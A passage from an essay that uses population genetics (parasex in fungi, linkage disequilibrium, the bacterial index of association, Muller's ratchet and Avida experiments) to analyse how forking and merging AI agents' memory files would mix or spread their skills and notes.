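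### Fungi that fuse first and prune later

A union merge can still be the first half of something like sex. Cells of the yeast *Candida albicans* have chromosomes in pairs, as human cells do. When two cells of opposite mating types fuse, the fused cell has four copies of each chromosome, two from each parent. Nobody has observed meiosis in this species, but *The Parasexual Cycle in Candida albicans Provides an Alternative Pathway to Meiosis* (Forche, Alby and colleagues, 2008) describes how the fused cells lose chromosomes at random, often until they have about two of each.

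Biologists call this parasex. *Parasexuality of Candida Species* credits the geneticist Guido Pontecorvo with first describing it, in a mold, in 1953. Random chromosome loss does separate the parents' variants. If a cell keeps two of its four copies of a chromosome at random, there are six possible pairs. Four have one copy from each parent, and two have both copies from the same parent. So in a third of cases, the cell loses one parent's variants on that chromosome.

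Parasex is also messier than meiosis. According to *Evolution and strain diversity advance exploration of Candida albicans biology*, chromosome loss is uncoordinated and often leaves cells with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. The fused cell may instead keep all its chromosomes and continue dividing, as an agent may keep everything after a union merge.

*Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas disease, seems to do something similar. Weedall and Hall describe an experiment with two strains, each resistant to a different drug. Mixed infections produced parasites resistant to both, apparently because cells had fused and then lost chromosomes. Like the skills of forks A and B, the two resistances are easy to recognize when they appear together.

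For agents, the equivalent would be a union merge followed by pruning. Suppose the merged agent M later deletes the SQLite note. If M is the only agent left, the deletion is just a delayed choice, and the SQLite note no longer exists in the population. For the alternatives to separate, M has to fork before it prunes, and the forks have to prune differently, so that one keeps Postgres and the other keeps SQLite. A population that merges by union and forks would meet the condition only if it then prunes.

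### A merge that its designer calls meiosis

Clawling's *Haploid Meiosis and Digital Speciation* describes agents designed for their owners to breed. Each agent's "genome" is a set of text files. To mate two agents, the software loads both genomes, up to 200 KB in total, and a language model writes a single new genome of at most 80 KB. The model's instructions are to merge the contents, remove duplicates and decide which traits survive. The software records each child's parents in an entry such as "alice x bob". Clawling presents this as a design and reports no results from breeding.

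Clawling's agents are comparable to haploid cells, which have one copy of each chromosome. In malaria parasites, haploid cells fuse, briefly carry two sets of chromosomes, and return to one through meiosis. The agents likewise combine two sets of files and immediately reduce them to one. The size cap forces this reduction once both parents reach the 80 KB limit, because the child can keep at most half of their combined 160 KB. The union doubles a rare entry's frequency, and the cap would cancel this by halving it if the model dropped material at random.

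But the model doesn't drop material at random, which is the main difference from meiosis. In Clawling, the model is meant to keep the most meaningful content, so an entry's chance of survival depends on how important the model rates it. If the model keeps some type of confident-sounding note 80% of the time instead of 50%, that type becomes 1.6 times as common each round while it is rare, even if the notes are false. Meiosis also gives each egg one version of every gene, apart from occasional errors, whereas a model that has to save space may remove a topic completely, even if both parents had notes on it.

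Clawling relies on selection to deal with bad results and concedes that most of the agents "will be full of garbage". Breeders would mate the good ones again. That could work if they can tell which agents are good, and if each pair has several children, so that alternatives lost in one can survive in another. The design allows children of the same pair to differ, since the model's output varies from one run to the next.

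The page also predicts "speciation", on the grounds that owners with powerful computers will use better models to write the children. This would make the agents different, but species form when groups stop interbreeding, and nothing in the design prevents these owners' agents from mating with agents from less powerful computers.

### How often agents have to merge

Occasional selective merges might have no noticeable effect on a population of thousands. Shoemaker, Chen and Garud (2021) explain in *Comparative Population Genetics in the Human Gut Microbiome* that when bacteria rarely recombine, evolution mostly changes how common whole genotypes are, whereas frequent recombination lets individual variants become more or less common almost independently of each other.

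Geneticists measure this with linkage disequilibrium, the degree to which variants at two loci occur together more or less often than chance predicts. If p(A) and p(B) are the shares of the population with variants A and B, and p(AB) is the share with both, then

D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B)

Suppose half the agents in a population descend from the security fork and have only its skill, while the other half have only the writing skill. No agent has both, so D = 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

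Now let a share m of each round's new agents come from selective merges between random partners, while the rest are plain forks. Let c be the chance that a merged agent gets the two loci from different parents. Plain forks keep their parents' combinations, and so do merged agents that get both loci from one parent. The remaining share, mc, have a random combination. Therefore

D′ = (1 − mc)D

With m = 0.1 and c = 0.5, D shrinks by 5% per round and halves in about 13.5 rounds. If only one new agent in a hundred comes from a merge, D takes 138 rounds to halve. The formula assumes a large population and no selection.

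The value of c depends on how the merge works, and it varies more among merges than it does in meiosis. If a merge takes 95% of its entries from one parent, c is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and with m = 0.1 the halving time rises to about 73 rounds. If a merge always takes each file whole from one parent, entries in the same file have c = 0 and are never separated, however often the agents merge. An owner who takes the security skill from one parent and the writing skill from the other makes c equal to 1 for that pair, whereas in ordinary meiosis c averages at most about one half.

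There is no fixed value of D below which a population becomes sexual. With weekly rounds, a halving time of 13.5 rounds is about three months. A population of agents could then look sexual in entries that are years old, which would be well mixed, and clonal in last month's notes, which would still be confined to the lineages that wrote them.

Union merges make D harder to interpret because they remove variation. If every agent in the example merges with a random partner by union, half of the new agents have both skills and three quarters have each one, so D is 0.5 − 0.75² = −0.0625. After a few more rounds D is close to zero, but only because nearly every agent has both skills. A D near zero is therefore evidence of recombination only if agents still differ in which skills they have.

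### The range in bacteria

To measure association across many loci, biologists count the loci at which each pair of individuals differs. They then compare the variance of these counts, V_O, with V_E, the variance they would expect if the loci were independent. Kim and Cho (2015), in *Genotypic Diversity and Population Structure of Vibrio vulnificus Strains*, give the index of association as

I_A = V_O / V_E − 1

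The index of association is zero on average if the variants combine at random. With ten independent loci, each with two equally common variants, the number of loci at which a pair differs has a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the population instead has two equally common clones that differ at all ten loci, half of the pairs differ at none and half at ten. The variance is then 25, and the index is 25/2.5 − 1 = 9. The index grows with the number of loci, so researchers often divide it by the number of loci minus one, which gives 1 here.

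Smith, Smith and colleagues (1993), in *How clonal are bacteria?*, tested several species this way. *Salmonella* was clonal at every level they examined. *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhea, was at the other extreme. Its variants were combined at random, a condition biologists call panmictic. (Kim and Cho quote the index as 0.04 for *N. gonorrhoeae* and 18.35 for the plant pathogen *Pseudomonas syringae*, but they call *N. gonorrhoeae* clonal and *P. syringae* panmictic, which is the wrong way around.)

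So a population that multiplies only by division can be anything from clonal to thoroughly mixed. Crits-Christoph, Olm and colleagues (2020), in *Soil bacterial populations are shaped by recombination and gene-specific selection*, cite some hot spring bacteria that recombine almost freely and one soil species that hardly recombines. In the 19 soil species they studied themselves, they often found recombinant variants at 7 to 36% of loci.

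Smith and colleagues also found two patterns that could mislead someone measuring agents. In *Neisseria meningitidis*, the loci were associated only because a few types had recently multiplied explosively. When the researchers corrected for this, the population was effectively panmictic. Agents could show the same kind of association if thousands of people had forked one popular agent last week. The *Rhizobium meliloti* sample contained two groups that recombined almost freely within themselves but didn't exchange genes with each other. Two companies that each merged only their own agents would produce this pattern.

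Recombination can matter even where it is rare. In *A multilocus sequence analysis scheme for characterization of Flavobacterium columnare isolates*, Ashrafi, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2015) studied a fish pathogen on Finnish farms. The population's standardized index was 0.292, so it was partly clonal, and they estimated that mutation had occurred about seven times as often as recombination. Yet they also estimated that recombination had introduced almost three times as much of the diversity, because one event can change many DNA letters at once. This second estimate is rough, with a range from 0.44 to 6.6 times as much. A merge likewise changes much more than one new note does, so comparing the number of merges with the number of notes would understate the effect of merging.

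Anyone with access to a few hundred agents could calculate the index for them. As with merging, the difficult step is deciding which entries occupy the same locus. A sensible start would be a list of questions with a few possible answers, such as which database the project uses and how many notes the agent loads. The researcher could then repeat the calculation, counting each set of identical agents once, as Ashrafi and colleagues did with their bacteria. Comparing the result with a log of forks and merges would show whether the merges had caused any mixing.

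### What a population gains from recombination

The standard argument for sex is that it can combine useful changes from separate lineages. Without it, a lineage has to acquire them one after another.

Suppose an owner runs 100 identical agents that could each discover ten useful skills. Each week, each agent has a 1% chance of discovering any given skill that it lacks. An owner who only forks could pick the best agent at the end of each week and replace the other 99 with copies of it. The best agent gains one new skill almost every week, sometimes two, but the owner loses the other agents' discoveries by replacing them. Getting an agent with all ten skills takes between nine and ten weeks on average.

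If the owner instead merges all the week's discoveries into one agent and forks that, no discovery is lost. Each week, any given missing skill then has a 63% chance of being discovered by at least one agent, and an agent with all ten exists after about three and a half weeks on average. Merging saves time only by combining discoveries that different agents make in the same week. With two agents instead of 100, two discoveries would rarely coincide, so merging would save very little time.

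This example uses a union merge and assumes that every skill is useful and harmless. When some entries are harmful, selective merging has a further advantage. Crits-Christoph and colleagues explain that in a clonal population, the rest of the genome spreads along with a beneficial variant, whereas recombination lets the variant spread on its own. If an owner forks an agent a thousand times because it is excellent at security reviews, all thousand copies also inherit any false notes the original wrote about the database. Merging only the security skill into other agents spreads the skill without those notes.

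Harmful changes can also build up over time. The geneticist Hermann Muller argued in 1964 that an asexual population irreversibly accumulates harmful mutations, a process that *Sex in protists* describes under its later name, Muller's ratchet. When the last individuals without a new mutation die by chance, the population can't get back to its earlier state, except by a rare reverse mutation. Sex can restore it. If A has one false note and B has a different one, and a merge picks each version at random, a quarter of the merged agents will have neither. (A union merge gives all of them both.)

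The ratchet should be a smaller problem for agents than for animals. An owner who saved a clean copy can restart it, and an agent can delete a false note without needing a partner. Weedall and Hall suggest that microbes with enormous populations may not need sex to counter the ratchet either. For agents, the ratchet matters mainly when nobody knows which notes are false, because a copy saved before the error would then be hard to identify. Selection among recombined agents might remove the false note without anyone finding it.

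### What recombination costs

Recombination also breaks up combinations that work. Suppose five entries in A's memory depend on one another, such as a skill and four notes on the tools it uses, and B has five of its own that also work together. If a merge picks each of the five at random from A or B, the chance that all five come from the same parent is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The other 94% of merged agents have a mixture that may not work. New combinations in bacteria, like mutations, are probably harmful more often than useful. The successful ones are easy to find in bacterial genomes today, but this is because the bacteria with bad ones left no descendants.

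Sex has other drawbacks for animals, such as having to find a mate. An agent's owner can avoid several of them. The parents can stay in storage while the owner makes 20 merged agents from the same pair, tests them all, and forks the best. The winning combination then stays together as long as its copies only fork. But each test takes time and computing, and a test on a few tasks may miss a broken combination that matters only in unusual situations.

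Merging can also reduce diversity. When *Tetrahymena* cells mate, two different cells become two identical ones. If all the agents in a population regularly merge with one another, they may all end up with the same methods and mistakes. A selective merge can lose variety faster than random choice would, because a language model choosing between the same two notes will tend to pick the same one every time. But forking the best agent every week reduces diversity even faster, so this loss seems to be a drawback of merging mainly when the alternative is to leave separate lineages alone.

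More variation doesn't automatically lead to faster improvement either. In an experiment that Souza, Turner and Lenski published in 1997, laboratory populations of *E. coli* received genes from other strains. The populations became more varied, as expected, but did not adapt faster or further than populations that received no genes.

### Recombination in digital organisms

Computer scientists and biologists were studying sex in programs long before anyone merged AI agents. *Context matters* describes Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. Each program's genome is a list of instructions, and the experimenter chooses whether offspring inherit it from one parent or two. Researchers can therefore run the same population with and without sex, which is rarely practical with animals.

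In 2006 Misevic, Ofria and Lenski used Avida to compare 200 populations, some sexual and some asexual, over more than 10,000 generations. The sexual programs evolved more modular genomes, in which instructions for different functions overlapped less and instructions for the same function were closer together. That would make recombination less destructive, because swapping a section is less likely to split a function. So the harm from broken combinations may depend partly on a population's history of recombination.

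Agents don't have to wait thousands of generations for this. An owner can store each skill in its own file with the notes it depends on, and have the merge treat the file as a unit. This sets c to zero within each file and leaves it high between files. Forks that have never merged have had no reason to organize their memories this way, so their first merge may be the most damaging.

A comparison with and without recombination can still be misleading. Crossing two programs changes both a great deal, and a large random change sometimes helps whatever its source. In 1995 the computer scientist Terry Jones proposed a control called the headless chicken test, in which each parent is crossed with a randomly generated partner instead of another member of the population. The crossing procedure is the same, but the partner contains nothing that evolved. If the population improves just as much with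 random partners, recombination is only acting as a large mutation. Jones found that real partners helped on problems with clearly separable parts, but random partners did as well or better on some other problems.

For forks A and B, the equivalent of the random partner is a donor with no useful information, a control that the experiments on shared records lacked. A file of random characters would make the test too easy, because a language model would discard it. A better control would be a copy of B with its useful entries replaced by plausible but irrelevant ones.

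Merges with the real B should do clearly better on the writing tasks than merges with the substitute. They should also be compared with B itself, because if a merged agent writes as well as B but has lost A's security skill, merging has only replaced A with B.
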